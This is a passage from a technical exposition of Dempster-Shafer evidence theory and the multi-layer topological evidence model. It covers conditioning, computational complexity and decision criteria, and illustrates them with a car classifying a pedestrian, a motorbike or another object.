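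Pinto Prieto and colleagues also point out that the strict standard can leave the car in total ignorance when the reports all contradict each other, and they would like the model to explain why. Confident reports of a pedestrian, a motorbike and some other object give the same belief function as three sensors that are switched off. The masses on the selections differ between the two situations, so a system could display the masses next to the beliefs.

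### Sources with several focal sets

The model handles only reports with one focal set besides the whole set. Pinto Prieto leaves the extension to reports with more focal sets for later work. Many sensors produce such reports, including the neural classifier whose counts of 8, 1 and 0 gave masses of 0.667 on "pedestrian", 0.083 on "motorbike" and 0.25 on ignorance.

An engineer could try to break such an output into simple reports. "Pedestrian, 0.727" and "motorbike, 0.25" give exactly these masses under Dempster's rule. If any argument counts and the allocation is the intersection, the substitution is harmless. If only dense arguments count, the classifier's two reports contradict each other, and its belief in a pedestrian drops from 0.667 to 0. A network of this kind nearly always outputs a little evidence for a second class, so the driver-assist car would almost never assign any belief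 to a pedestrian. The designers would have to ignore small masses, and so would again have to choose a cut-off, as in the purely topological account.

The model also stores only one certainty for each set of states, so if two cameras both report "pedestrian, 0.45", their reports must first be merged into one with certainty 0.70. If the cameras are independent, merging their reports doesn't change the result, because an allocation depends only on the sets involved.

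Independence is still necessary for calculating the degrees of belief, because δ multiplies the certainties. If the driver-assist car merges two reports of "motorbike, 0.75" from the same image as though they were independent, its belief in "pedestrian or motorbike" rises from 0.711 to 0.925, although the second report may have added no information. The set of propositions with positive belief doesn't change. Pinto Prieto suggests replacing the product in δ with an operation like those in Denœux's rules for dependent sources, but doesn't develop the idea.

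### Follow-up work and the missing trial

In a 2023 conference poster, *A New Model to Merge Uncertain Evidence and Compute Justified Belief*, de Haan, Pinto Prieto and Özgün invited people who run data experiments with contradictory, incomplete and uncertain evidence to try the model. Three years later, no one appears to have published a trial on recorded sensor data, so there is no evidence on whether the driver-assist setting reduces false alarms or how many pedestrians it would miss.

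Manes extended the model to cases where a fact becomes certain, and published the Python code with a worked notebook. Manes also mentions an implementation in a 2026 demonstration by Compagno, Kalo and Groth, whose code is available as *A Prototyping Environment for Comparing Neuro-symbolic Diagnostic Assistants*. One agent sabotages a physical or simulated machine and another has to find the fault. The environment would be a good place to test the model, because the experimenter knows the true state and can count how often each setting leads to the right diagnosis.

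ILLC's *The Pineapple Incident* (2026) also applies the model to an episode of the television series *How I Met Your Mother*, in which a character wakes up with no memory of the night before, a sprained ankle, a stranger in his bed and a pineapple on the bedside table. The example shows clearly how the layers work, but a fictional plot provides no frequencies for checking the certainties.

Manes lists several gaps in the theory. The model has no procedure for learning uncertain information, removing evidence or handling several agents who exchange information. It covers only finite sets of states, and it still needs a logic with a complete set of axioms. Pinto Prieto also asks whether combining and separating bodies of evidence within the model follows simple laws, for example whether the order matters. This has practical consequences for a car, because a system that uses Dempster's rule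 can store one combined mass function and update it, whereas the multi-layer model needs the original reports, since the combined beliefs don't show which selections produced them.

*A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) connects the two theories differently, starting from an ordinary probability measure on the states and letting the meaning of a piece of evidence vary from state to state. Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief then follow from the probabilities, as a cautious measure of how far the evidence supports a proposition. Because all the evidence shares one set of states and one probability measure, the approach also allows a new way to combine belief functions, which is still under study. The shared measure could in principle represent dependence between sources, whereas the multi-layer model has to assume that they are independent.

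## Updating when a fact becomes certain

The multi-layer model accepts only reports with a certainty below 1, but a car sometimes learns something it can treat as certain. Suppose that this time the object is not a motorbike, and the car's lidar shows at close range that the object has no wheels. The designers could enter "not a motorbike" as a fourth uncertain report, or let the car delete the two motorbike states from its list.

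In Dempster-Shafer theory, deletion is the limit of adding ever more certain reports:

| Certainty of "not a motorbike" | Motorbike | Pedestrian | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such report | 0.623 | 0.170 | 0.900 |
| 0.9 | 0.142 | 0.386 | 0.900 |
| 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.443 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.900 |

The last two rows are nearly the same, but, as with any mass of 1, no later report can undo the deletion.

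In the topological account, the result depends on how the car treats "not a motorbike". If the car adds it as another report, "dynamic" and "motorbike" still form a maximal consistent family, so the car still believes only that the object is moving and is a pedestrian or a motorbike. If the car instead deletes the motorbike states, that family disappears.

### Two rules for conditional belief

Dempster's conditioning treats the fact B as a report with mass 1 and applies Dempster's rule. Each focal set shrinks to the part of it that lies inside B, the rule discards the sets that have no such part, and the remaining masses are rescaled. In terms of beliefs and plausibilities,

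Bel(A given B) = (Bel(A or not-B) − Bel(not-B)) / (1 − Bel(not-B))
Pl(A given B) = Pl(A and B) / Pl(B)

Before the update, the car's belief in "pedestrian or motorbike" is 0.792 and its belief in "motorbike" is 0.623. Its belief in a pedestrian given "not a motorbike" is therefore (0.792 − 0.623)/(1 − 0.623) = 0.45. This equals the certainty of the pedestrian classifier's report, as it should, because if the object is not a motorbike, the motorbike classifier was wrong and its output no longer counts against the pedestrian classifier. Belief in "the car should stop" rises from 0.170 to 0.45, and belief in "the car may drive on" falls from 0.560 to 0.

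One can accept this formula without accepting Dempster's rule. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule but derives the same formula from its own definition of conditional belief.

Fagin and Halpern (1990), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, start instead from the family of probability distributions that give every proposition at least its degree of belief. They condition each distribution on B in the ordinary way and take the lowest and highest results, which gives

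Bel(A given B) = Bel(A and B) / (Bel(A and B) + Pl(not-A and B))
Pl(A given B) = Pl(A and B) / (Pl(A and B) + Bel(not-A and B))

provided that Bel(B) is above 0. For the pedestrian this is 0.170/(0.170 + 0.208) = 0.45, the same as Dempster's value. For "dynamic", however, Dempster's formula gives 0.90 and the Fagin-Halpern formula gives 0.153/(0.153 + 0.038) = 0.80.

The difference comes from the mass of 0.187 on "dynamic", which covers moving motorbikes and other moving objects. Dempster's formula moves all of it to the moving objects that are not motorbikes. The family of distributions includes one that puts all of it on "dynamic motorbike". In that distribution, learning that the object is not a motorbike removes the 0.187. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) describes the Fagin-Halpern rule as the more conservative of the two. Cuzzolin likewise reports a finding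 that Dempster's intervals lie inside those from Bayesian updating.

Fagin and Halpern explain what each rule assumes with a two-stage process. Suppose the possible states fall into separate groups. One process picks a group with known probabilities, and a second picks a state from that group in an unknown way. Their formula gives the best available bounds. Dempster's formula gives the right bounds only if the second process picks a state in B whenever the group contains one. Fagin and Halpern call this assumption somewhat unnatural, and it produced the odd answer of 1/2 for Art in the three prisoners puzzle.

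The car's 0.9, though, is the probability that the movement sensor is trustworthy, and a trustworthy sensor is right about movement whatever type of object it sees. Learning that the object is not a motorbike doesn't contradict the sensor's report, so it gives the car no reason to lower the 0.9. The more cautious 0.80 would be sensible if the sensor worked better on motorbikes than on other objects, which a manufacturer can check in its recordings.

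The caution can also go too far. Suppose that the pedestrian classifier is off, so that the car has only "dynamic, 0.9" and "motorbike, 0.75", and the car then learns that the object has no wheels and so is not a motorbike. The 1990 formula is undefined here because belief in "not a motorbike" was 0. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, drops the requirement that this belief be positive and conditions only the distributions that give "not a motorbike" some probability. The probability of "dynamic" then ranges from 0 to 1, so the car would lose everything it knew about the object's movement. Dempster's formula still gives 0.9.

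Halpern also shows that belief and plausibility may not contain enough information for updating. Two bags each hold 100 marbles, which can be red, blue or yellow. The first has at most 50 blue marbles and at most 50 yellow ones, and the second has equal numbers of blue and yellow. For every proposition about the color of a marble drawn at random, the lowest and highest probabilities are the same for both bags. But if we learn that the marble isn't red, the probability that it's blue can be anything from 0 to 1 for the first bag and is exactly 1/2 for the second. Anyone who reads belief functions as probability bounds should therefore store the original constraints too.

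### Restricting the topological model

In the logic of knowledge, a public announcement is a statement that everyone accepts as true, after which the states that contradict it drop out. For a topological model of evidence, an announcement of B has three effects:

- The possible states are now the states in B.
- Each piece of evidence shrinks to the part of it inside B, and pieces with no such part disappear.
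- The open sets shrink in the same way.

After the announcement "not a motorbike", the car has four states left. The motorbike report disappears, "pedestrian" stays as it was, and "dynamic" now covers a dynamic pedestrian and a moving object of some other type. The only state the two remaining reports share is a dynamic pedestrian. Every nonempty open set contains this state, so the set containing only "dynamic pedestrian" is dense. The car therefore fully believes that the object is a moving pedestrian.

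Conditional belief describes what the car would believe if it learned B, without changing the model. The car believes A conditional on B if it can strengthen every argument consistent with B to one that is also consistent with B and supports "if B, then A". Before it receives any lidar report, the car believes "dynamic pedestrian" conditional on "not a motorbike", although it has no unconditional belief in a pedestrian. Manes notes that conditional belief alone does not support a sequence of updates, because it produces no new model. A public announcement produces a new model, which later announcements can update.

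For propositions about the states themselves, belief after the announcement of B always agrees with belief conditional on B. Suppose that the car believes A after the announcement, and take any argument V consistent with B. The part of V inside B then contains a nonempty open set of the restricted model that supports A. This set is the part inside B of some open set W in the original model, and the intersection of V and W is the strengthened argument that conditional belief requires. For the converse, we only have to restrict the strengthened argument to B.

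The full belief in a dynamic pedestrian depends on a report with certainty 0.45. Dempster's conditioning gives "dynamic pedestrian" a belief of 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 and leaves "some other object" with a plausibility of 0.55. If the pedestrian report had a certainty of 0.05, the Dempster-Shafer belief would fall to 0.045, but the topological belief would be the same. The topological model supports belief in "pedestrian" because no remaining evidence contradicts it. No evidence in this car could, since neither classifier can report "some other object", so the absence of contrary evidence partly reflects which detectors the manufacturer installed.

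For a car that should stop for pedestrians, this error is on the safe side. But if the car had learned instead that the object is not a pedestrian, the topological model would have it believe "dynamic motorbike", and therefore that it may drive on. The Dempster-Shafer belief in "the car may drive on" would equal the certainty of the movement report. A certainty of 0.9 may be enough to act on, but a car using the topological model would also drive on if the certainty were 0.05. Leaving out the strength of reports is therefore riskier after a fact has ruled out all sides but one, because disagreement no longer prevents the car from committing to a belief.

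### Updating the multi-layer model

Manes's procedure combines the two approaches. It restricts the sets as an announcement does and keeps the certainties:

1. Delete the states outside B.
2. Shrink each report to the part of it inside B, and drop any report that has no such part.
3. If several reports now support the same set, merge them into one with certainty 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …
4. Apply the designers' standard again to find the justifications among the new open sets.
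5. Calculate the masses δ of the new selections, apply the allocation rule to them again, and compute the beliefs as before.

When the car learns "not a motorbike", step 2 leaves "dynamic, 0.9" and "pedestrian, 0.45", and there is nothing to merge. The masses are 0.405 on both reports together, 0.495 on "dynamic" alone, 0.045 on "pedestrian" alone and 0.055 on neither. With intersections as the allocation, belief in a pedestrian is 0.405 + 0.045 = 0.45. The smallest dense set gives the same answer here, and so do both standards, because every nonempty open set is now dense. The driver-assist car, which had a belief of 0 in a pedestrian, now agrees with the self-driving car. (With the union, the belief is only 0.045.)

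Step 3 would matter if a second camera had reported "pedestrian or motorbike" with certainty 0.5. Once the motorbike states are ruled out, this report also means "pedestrian", and the merged report has certainty 1 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725. Manes proves that the merging formula gives the same certainty as conditioning each report by Dempster's rule and then combining the results.

The justifications and allocated sets must be recalculated after the update, because cutting the old ones down to B can give wrong results. In a different example, the reports "pedestrian or motorbike" and "motorbike or other" are compatible because both allow a motorbike, and each is a justification even under the strictest standard. Without the motorbike states, they become "pedestrian" and "other", which contradict each other, so neither should still pass that standard. The smallest dense set for the two reports was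 "motorbike", and cutting it down would leave nothing, whereas recalculating gives "pedestrian or other".

This solution requires the standard to be a general rule, such as "accept only dense arguments". If the designers had instead listed the acceptable justifications, the car would have no rule to apply to the new sets. Manes credits Özgün with pointing out this limitation at the thesis defence.

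### Four requirements

Manes argues that any conditioning procedure for the model should meet four requirements:

- **Smaller state space.** Only the states in B remain possible.
- **Rescaled masses.** No mass stays on sets that reach outside B, and the remaining masses sum to 1.
- **Preserved standard.** The agent uses the same standard of justification and the same allocation rule as before.
- **Repeatability.** The result is another multi-layer model, so the agent can update it again. Learning two facts one after the other gives the same result as learning both at once.

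Manes phrases the second requirement as discarding all mass on sets that B does not contain. Taken literally, this would also discard the 0.187 on "dynamic" and the 0.021 of ignorance from the car's combined masses. Only "pedestrian" and "dynamic pedestrian" would keep any mass, so belief in a pedestrian would rise to 1. The procedure avoids this because it shrinks the reports before it assigns any mass.

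To check the fourth requirement, suppose the car learns that the object isn't a motorbike and then that it is moving. Belief in "dynamic pedestrian" rises from 0.405 to 0.45, whichever fact the car learns first. Merging preserves this independence from order because it multiplies doubts, and a product doesn't depend on how we group its factors.

### What the procedure recovers

Manes proves that, for the strictest standard with the smallest dense set, a proposition has positive belief after the update exactly when the topological agent believes it after the public announcement. For the car, the propositions with positive belief are those that contain "dynamic pedestrian", though the updated belief values for some of them are low.

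Manes also proves that positive belief after the update matches conditional belief in the original model if the agent already had positive belief in both the fact and the conclusion. The match also holds for the car, which had neither belief. The condition is unnecessary for propositions about the states, because conditional belief and public announcement always give the same result for them.

If any argument counts and the allocation is the intersection, the procedure gives the same beliefs as applying Dempster's conditioning to the final masses. Manes proves this assuming that every report overlaps the fact, all the reports are consistent with each other, and some mass survives. The third condition alone is enough, because the order of combination doesn't matter in Dempster's rule. We can therefore combine the fact with each report first, and a report that contradicts the fact then becomes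 pure ignorance, which has the same effect as dropping it. The car example violates the first two conditions, but both methods still give 0.45.

Manes's more general criterion, which is meant to be necessary and sufficient, is too strict for the same reason. It requires the recalculated set for every selection of reports to equal the intersection of the old set with B. For the selection containing only the motorbike report, the recalculated set contains all four remaining states and the intersection is empty, yet the two methods agree on every belief.

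In other settings the methods do come apart. These are the beliefs in a pedestrian:

| Standard | Allocation | Before | Manes's procedure | Dempster's conditioning of the final masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any argument | Intersection | 0.170 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Any argument | Smallest dense set | 0.1125 | 0.45 | 0.766 |
| Dense only | Intersection | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Dense only | Smallest dense set | 0 | 0.45 | 0.711 |

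With the smallest dense set, the final masses include cases in which both classifiers are trustworthy, and these cases support "pedestrian or motorbike". Conditioning turns that into support for a pedestrian, as if the motorbike classifier's mistake were evidence for one. With the dense-only standard and intersections, the model had already discarded all the pedestrian evidence before the lidar reading arrived. Manes's procedure avoids both errors because it goes back to the stored reports.

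The procedure does not remove the jump in belief between a nearly certain report and a certain fact. If the driver-assist car treats the lidar's "not a motorbike" reading as a report with certainty 0.9999, the motorbike report still contradicts "pedestrian", and belief in a pedestrian stays at 0. If the car treats the reading as a fact, the belief is 0.45. Under Dempster's rule, the two beliefs would differ by less than 0.0001. Designers who use the strict standard therefore have to decide which readings count as facts, and a mistake in either direction could be serious.

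## Computing the result fast enough

With three reports, the car had eight selections to consider, one for each combination of trustworthy and worthless reports. Each additional report doubles the number. Ten reports give 1,024 selections, 20 give 1,048,576 and 40 give about a trillion. The car has to redo the calculation many times a second.

A program can often avoid listing the selections by combining the reports one at a time and adding up the masses that fall on the same set. The car's six states form 63 nonempty sets, so the program never stores more than 63 masses. A simple report has two focal sets, so combining it takes at most 126 multiplications, and combining 20 reports takes at most 2,520.

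This no longer helps when the list of states is long too. *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief* (Wilson 2013, but dating from the early 1990s) gives a limit of 2^q masses for simple reports, where q is the number of reports or the number of states, whichever is smaller. Chaveroche, Davoine and Cherfaoui (2020) write in *Focal points and their implications for Möbius Transforms and Dempster-Shafer Theory* that calculations can become difficult beyond about a dozen states. A car would pass that point if it reasoned about several objects jointly, since ten objects with six states each have about 60 million joint states. Ten separate lists have 60 states in total, and they are enough as long as no report links two objects, as "one of these two is a pedestrian" would.

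### Why a grid cell is cheap

A cell in a robot's map has two states, occupied and free, and therefore three masses: o on "occupied", f on "free" and u on ignorance. Dempster's rule combines the stored masses with a new reading as follows:

K = o1 × f2 + f1 × o2
o = (o1 × o2 + o1 × u2 + u1 × o2) / (1 − K)
f = (f1 × f2 + f1 × u2 + u1 × f2) / (1 − K)
u = u1 × u2 / (1 − K)

Adding the thousandth reading to a map cell takes as much computation as adding the first, because the cell stores only three numbers and no earlier readings. A map of a million cells needs three million numbers.

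The drawback is that the robot treats each cell as a separate question. Suppose a sonar echo is evidence that at least one of the five cells in a cone is occupied. Masses on the individual cells can't represent that. A joint model could, but even 100 cells have 2^100 joint states.

### What #P-completeness means

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems in which each candidate is easy to check. For example, it is easy to check whether one school timetable avoids all clashes, but counting all the timetables that do may mean going through an enormous number of candidates. A problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and every other problem in #P can be translated into it efficiently.

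Pekka Orponen proved in 1990 that computing Dempster's rule is #P-complete. A method that was fast on every input could therefore also count valid timetables quickly. The count would show whether any valid timetable exists, and solving that problem quickly would mean that P equals NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP, but the question is open.

Orponen's proof used reports with several focal sets. Pinto Prieto and de Haan analysed the rule for bodies of evidence with different structures in *Using hierarchies to efficiently combine evidence with Dempster's rule of combination* (2022). Pinto Prieto proves that combining simple reports, like the car's, is just as hard in general. Three security cameras illustrate the proof. Camera 1 watches corridor A, camera 3 watches corridor B, and camera 2 watches both. Each reports with certainty 0.5 that there is no intruder where it is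 looking. The evidence establishes that there is no intruder at all if every corridor has at least one trustworthy camera. Five of the eight possible selections of trustworthy cameras meet this condition, so the belief in "no intruder" is 5/8. With many cameras and corridors, the belief is still the fraction of selections that cover every corridor, and counting those selections is #P-complete.

The problem stays hard even if no camera watches more than three corridors and the cameras never contradict each other, so the difficulty doesn't come from conflict.

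These results rule out a polynomial-time method (one whose running time grows like a fixed power of the input size) unless P equals NP. Kreinovich, Bernat and colleagues (1991) say in *Monte-Carlo methods make Dempster-Shafer formalism feasible* that exponential time is inevitable, but #P-completeness alone doesn't establish this.

### Faster arithmetic on short lists

Some sources, such as set-valued networks, have many focal sets. Combining two such sources on the six-state list can take 63 × 63 = 3,969 multiplications. Since Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities, a program can instead convert both mass functions to commonalities, do 63 multiplications and convert back.

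Kennes and Smets found the fastest conversions of this type in *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (2013, first presented in 1990). To convert masses to commonalities, the program goes through the states one by one. For each state x, it adds to the value of every set without x the current value of the same set with x included. After the last state, each set's value is the total mass of all the sets that contain it. Subtracting instead of adding reverses the conversion.

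| States | Additions, direct method | Additions, fast method |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 602 | 186 |
| 12 | 523,250 | 24,564 |
| 20 | 3,484,687,250 | 10,485,740 |

The fast method still has to handle every set, so each extra state roughly doubles the work. When there are few focal sets, it is better to use only those sets and their intersections. Chaveroche and colleagues show that these are enough for converting in both directions and for calculating the doubts that the cautious rule needs. For the car's combined masses, this means 6 sets out of 63.

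### Reports with a convenient structure

Jeff Barnett's *Computational Methods for A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1981) deals with reports that each confirm or deny a single state. The time then grows only linearly with the number of states. To see why, first merge all the reports about each state x into three masses: p_x for x, c_x against x, and r_x on ignorance. Before rescaling, the mass on x is

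p_x × (product of 1 − p_y over all other states y) + r_x × (product of c_y over all other states y)

The first term covers the cases in which the reports confirm x and no other state, and the second covers those in which they leave x open and rule out all the others. The total mass left after the conflict is removed has a similar formula. The car's two classifiers have this form on the short list "pedestrian", "motorbike" and "other", and the pedestrian's mass is 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125, as before. The report "dynamic" does not have this form, because it covers three of the six states, but the car can treat motion as a separate question.

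Reports that narrow 100 possible states to one or two are also easy to combine, though few sensors are that informative. Their intersections contain at most two states as well, so there are only 5,050 nonempty sets to track.

**Hierarchical evidence** is more common, especially in medicine. The reports form a hierarchy if any two of their sets are nested or disjoint, as with "infection", "bacterial infection" and "poisoning". Shafer and Logan found an exact polynomial-time method for this case in 1987. It works because reports in one branch affect the rest of the tree only through a few totals, which the program passes up and down. The method gives beliefs only for the sets in the hierarchy and their complements. Shenoy and Shafer extended it to more general trees of linked questions, but Wilson points out that the largest group of linked questions must still be small.

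Pinto Prieto and de Haan show that a program can quickly check whether the evidence fits a hierarchy, if it is allowed to replace any set with its complement. The evidence fits unless two reports can both be true, can both be false, and can each be true without the other. The car's evidence doesn't fit, because an object can be a moving pedestrian, a moving non-pedestrian, a static pedestrian or a static non-pedestrian.

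One remedy is to remove reports until the rest form a hierarchy. Finding the smallest number to remove is NP-hard, but for some methods the main part of the running time grows by a factor of only about 1.27 for each report that has to be removed. For the car, removing "dynamic" is enough, but that is its most certain report.

The other remedy is to group overlapping sets, combine the reports within each group exhaustively, and use the tree for the rest. Pinto Prieto gives the example of a patient whose fever could be caused by a bacterium, a virus, an autoimmune disease, a parasite or poisoning. Reports of "bacterium or virus" (0.9) and "virus or autoimmune disease" (0.85) overlap, so they form a group of three states. The sets in the other reports either contain this group or don't overlap it. The computation for the exhaustive part doubles with each state added to the largest group. This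 method wouldn't help the car, because its three reports merge into a group of five of the six states.

### Approximate answers

Wilson's method estimates a belief by simulation. In each trial, the program randomly marks each report as trustworthy, with probability equal to the report's certainty, and intersects the trustworthy reports. If the intersection is empty, it restarts the trial. The belief in P is approximately the share of trials in which the intersection lies inside P.

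The accuracy depends on the number of trials and not on the number of reports or states. With 1,000 trials the standard deviation is at most 0.016, and with 10,000 it is at most 0.005. Wilson's figures for a workstation of the time, with 1,000 trials and a conflict of 0.5, are:

| Reports and states | Simulation | Calculating all the masses (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of each | 7 seconds | At least 3 seconds |
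| 20 of each | 11 seconds | At least 1 minute |
| 30 of each | 15 seconds | At least 1 day |
| 50 of each | 25 seconds | At least 3,000 years |

Even a processor that did ten billion multiplications a second would need more than a day for the last entry.

Simulation becomes slow when the conflict K is high, because each usable trial takes 1/(1 − K) attempts on average. The car's three reports need about 1.5 attempts. Ten reports of "pedestrian, 0.45" and ten of "motorbike, 0.75" would need about 400. Wilson's optimism is therefore compatible with the finding by Kreinovich and colleagues that approximating Dempster's rule is infeasible in general. They also show that the rules of Smets and Yager have feasible methods. Neither rule rescales, so a simulation can use every trial.

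Another approximation is to keep only the largest masses after each combination. If the program moves the mass of 0.017 on "pedestrian" in the car's combined masses to ignorance, the belief in a pedestrian falls from 0.170 to 0.153, and no plausibility falls. But if it deletes the 0.021 on ignorance and rescales, the plausibility of "other static object" drops to 0, and no later report can restore it. The program should therefore move small masses to ignorance and never drop ignorance itself. *Faithful Approximations of Belief Functions* (2013) compares the running times of several approximations and notes that limiting the time for one of them would reduce its accuracy further.

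### Doing the hard part in advance

A car's designers know which sets its sensors can report, but the certainties change from moment to moment. Pinto Prieto uses this to move the expensive work to the design stage, with a technique called knowledge compilation. The designers write a logical formula that describes which selections of reports lead to which sets of states, and a program compiles it into an ordered binary decision diagram. This is a network of yes-or-no questions, always asked in the same order. (Pinto Prieto also names a wider class of circuits, but some of those don't allow fast exact counting.)

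A small diagram for the belief in a pedestrian has two tests. If the motorbike report is trustworthy, the result is 0. Otherwise, the result is 1 if the pedestrian report is trustworthy and 0 if it isn't. With the certainties as weights, the diagram gives 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125. A similar diagram gives 0.3375 for the conflict, so the belief is 0.1125/(1 − 0.3375), or about 0.170. If fog lowers the pedestrian classifier's certainty to 0.3, the car puts new weights into the same diagrams and gets 0.075/0.775, or about 0.10.

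The car can also withdraw a report by setting its certainty to 0. In Pinto Prieto's air traffic example, a system looking for the cause of a possible landing problem has reports of "weather or runway" (0.75), "flight sensors or pilot" (0.6) and "runway or flight sensors" (0.8). Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.44 in the runway and 0.22 in the flight sensors. If a storm is delayed and the system withdraws the "weather or runway" report, belief in the runway falls to 0 and belief in the flight sensors rises to 0.48. The system doesn't need to compile anything again to get these results.

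Compilation can take exponential time, and the diagram can be exponentially large. A report about an unforeseen set requires recompiling the diagram, and the method covers only reports with one focal set besides the whole set. For hierarchical evidence, however, Pinto Prieto constructs a diagram in polynomial time. This diagram gives the belief in any proposition, including those outside the hierarchy.

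### An efficient test for topological belief

The topological account doesn't need to count selections. Pinto Prieto gives a polynomial-time method, which amounts to the following:

1. For each state, intersect all the reports that contain it. If there are none, take the whole set.
2. Keep the intersections that contain no smaller one.
3. Believe P if it contains every set that was kept.

For the car's three reports, the method gives:

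| State | Reports that contain it | Intersection | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | No |
| Dynamic pedestrian | Dynamic, pedestrian | Dynamic pedestrian | Yes |
| Static motorbike | Motorbike | Motorbike | No |
| Dynamic motorbike | Dynamic, motorbike | Dynamic motorbike | Yes |
| Other static object | None | All six states | No |
| Other dynamic object | Dynamic | Dynamic | No |

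The car therefore believes exactly the propositions that contain both a dynamic pedestrian and a dynamic motorbike, which is the same answer as with the 14 open sets.

The method is correct because each kept set holds the common states of one maximal consistent family. If another report overlapped a kept set without containing it, the overlap would be a smaller intersection, and the larger set would not have been kept. With 50 states and 50 reports, the first step takes 2,500 membership checks, and comparing the results adds at most a few hundred thousand steps. The amount of work still depends on the number of states, so ten objects with 60 million joint states would be a problem here too.

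The topological method is fast because it ignores how certain each piece of evidence is. In the fever example, the patient's history also gives weak support to a parasite (0.1) and to poisoning (0.2). Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.76 that the cause is a virus. The topological method yields only the conclusion "virus, parasite or poisoning" unless someone removes the two weak reports first.

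### The multi-layer model

Pinto Prieto and colleagues prove that computing beliefs in the multi-layer model is #P-complete too. The problem is at least as hard as computing Dempster's rule because the model includes that rule as a special case for simple reports. It is no harder in the worst case because the computation still adds up the products δ(F) over the selections, and for each selection a program only has to find the allocated set and check whether it is a justification. The proof assumes that both steps take polynomial time, which is true for the smallest dense set and the dense-only standard because a program can run the topological method on the selected reports.

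The two methods are equally hard in the worst case, but their running times can differ. Dempster's rule can merge selections as it goes and never needs more than 63 masses for the car's six states. With the smallest dense set, a program can't merge selections just because they have the same intersection, and listing them for 20 different reports means going through 1,048,576. Simulation avoids listing them all. The program draws a selection at random, finds its allocated set and starts again if that set isn't a justification. For the driver-assist car with intersections, the program keeps only 0.1375 of the mass, so it would need about seven attempts for each usable trial.

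Manes gives polynomial-time algorithms for updating the model when a fact becomes certain. Shrinking and merging the reports takes little computation, but calculating the beliefs afterwards can be as hard as before, because the new fact may rule out very few states.

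## Choosing an action from belief and plausibility

The car must still choose whether to stop or drive on. Dempster's rule gave a belief of 0.170 and a plausibility of 0.377 that there is a pedestrian, but the choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose, leaving aside stationary objects, that failing to stop for a pedestrian has a loss of 10, stopping when there is no pedestrian has a loss of 3, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. If the probability of a pedestrian were p, driving on would have an expected loss of 10p and stopping would have one of 3(1 − p), so the car should stop whenever p is above 3/13, or about 0.231. This threshold lies between the belief and the plausibility, so the car needs a further rule to choose an action.

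### Criteria that always give an answer

Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the available rules. They all agree with ordinary expected loss when every mass lies on a single state, and differ in how they treat a mass on several states, which leaves open what the car will lose. The pessimistic criterion takes the largest loss in each focal set and the optimistic criterion takes the smallest:

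pessimistic loss = sum of m(A) × (largest loss in A) over all A
optimistic loss = sum of m(A) × (smallest loss in A) over all A
weighted loss = α × pessimistic loss + (1 − α) × optimistic loss

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism. Driving on has a pessimistic loss of 10 times the plausibility of a pedestrian and an optimistic loss of 10 times the belief. Stopping has losses of 3 times the plausibility and 3 times the belief of "not a pedestrian", which are 0.830 and 0.623.

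Two other criteria convert the masses into a probability for each state x and then calculate the expected loss as usual:

pignistic probability of x = sum of m(A) / (number of states in A) over all A that contain x
normalised plausibility of x = Pl(x) / (sum of Pl(y) over all states y)

The pignistic probability of a pedestrian is 0.239, the sum of the belief of 0.170, a third of the 0.187 mass on "dynamic" and a third of the 0.021 mass on ignorance. The normalised plausibility is 0.267, the sum of the plausibilities of the two pedestrian states (0.377 and 0.038) divided by the total for all six states (1.557).

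| Criterion | Loss from stopping | Loss from driving on | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2.49 | 3.77 | Stop |
| Optimistic | 1.87 | 1.70 | Drive on |
| Weighted, α = 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.74 | Stop |
| Pignistic probability, 0.239 | 2.28 | 2.39 | Stop |
| Normalised plausibility, 0.267 | 2.20 | 2.67 | Stop |

With the weighted criterion, the car stops if α is above 0.117. Jean-Yves Jaffray gave an axiomatic justification for a general version of this criterion and suggested a way to find α. The designers compare an outcome known only to lie between a given worst and best case with a gamble that gives the worst case with probability α and the best case otherwise. Their pessimism is the α at which they are indifferent between the two.

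The pessimistic criterion evaluates driving on as if the probability of a pedestrian were 0.377 and stopping as if it were 0.170, so it compares the two actions under assumptions that can't both be true.

### The effect of the list of states

The pignistic probability depends on how finely the designers divide the states. Suppose they split "other" into "bicycle" and "other", with no new evidence. Masses that covered three types now cover four, and the pignistic probability of a pedestrian falls from 0.239 to 0.222, which is below the threshold, so the car drives on. Normalised plausibility has the same weakness, though here it falls only to 0.233, and the decision changes only after one more split.

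Smets answered that the decision-maker must choose a "betting frame" before calculating the probability. Denœux replies that the basis for this choice is often unclear and that it is overlooked in many applications. He also reports a proof by Nic Wilson that, over all possible ways of refining the list of states, the pignistic expected loss ranges from the optimistic to the pessimistic value. The choice of list therefore plays the same role as α, although the pignistic criterion has no explicit parameter.

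The criterion can even favour an action that is never better than its rival. For example, suppose a vehicle can brake in two ways on a road that may be dry, wet or icy. Method A has losses of 0, 9 and 10 on these surfaces, and method B has losses of 0, 10 and 10. If we split the ignorance equally among the distinct possible losses, A's average loss is 6.33 and B's is 5, so the criterion favours B. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) contains an example of this kind. Splitting the ignorance among the three road surfaces avoids the mistake, because B's average loss is then 6.67 and A's is still 6.33.

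Jaffray's axioms rule out such cases by requiring that the value of a set of outcomes depend only on its worst and best members. This requirement excludes the pignistic criterion and leads to the weighted one, which rates A and B as equally good even though A is better on a wet road.

### Rules that can leave the choice open

Other rules remove only the actions that the evidence counts against clearly enough. They can be more useful when the car has a third option. Suppose it can also slow down, which costs 4 if there is a pedestrian and 1 if there isn't:

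| Action | Optimistic loss | Pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1.70 | 3.77 |
| Slow down | 1.51 | 2.13 |
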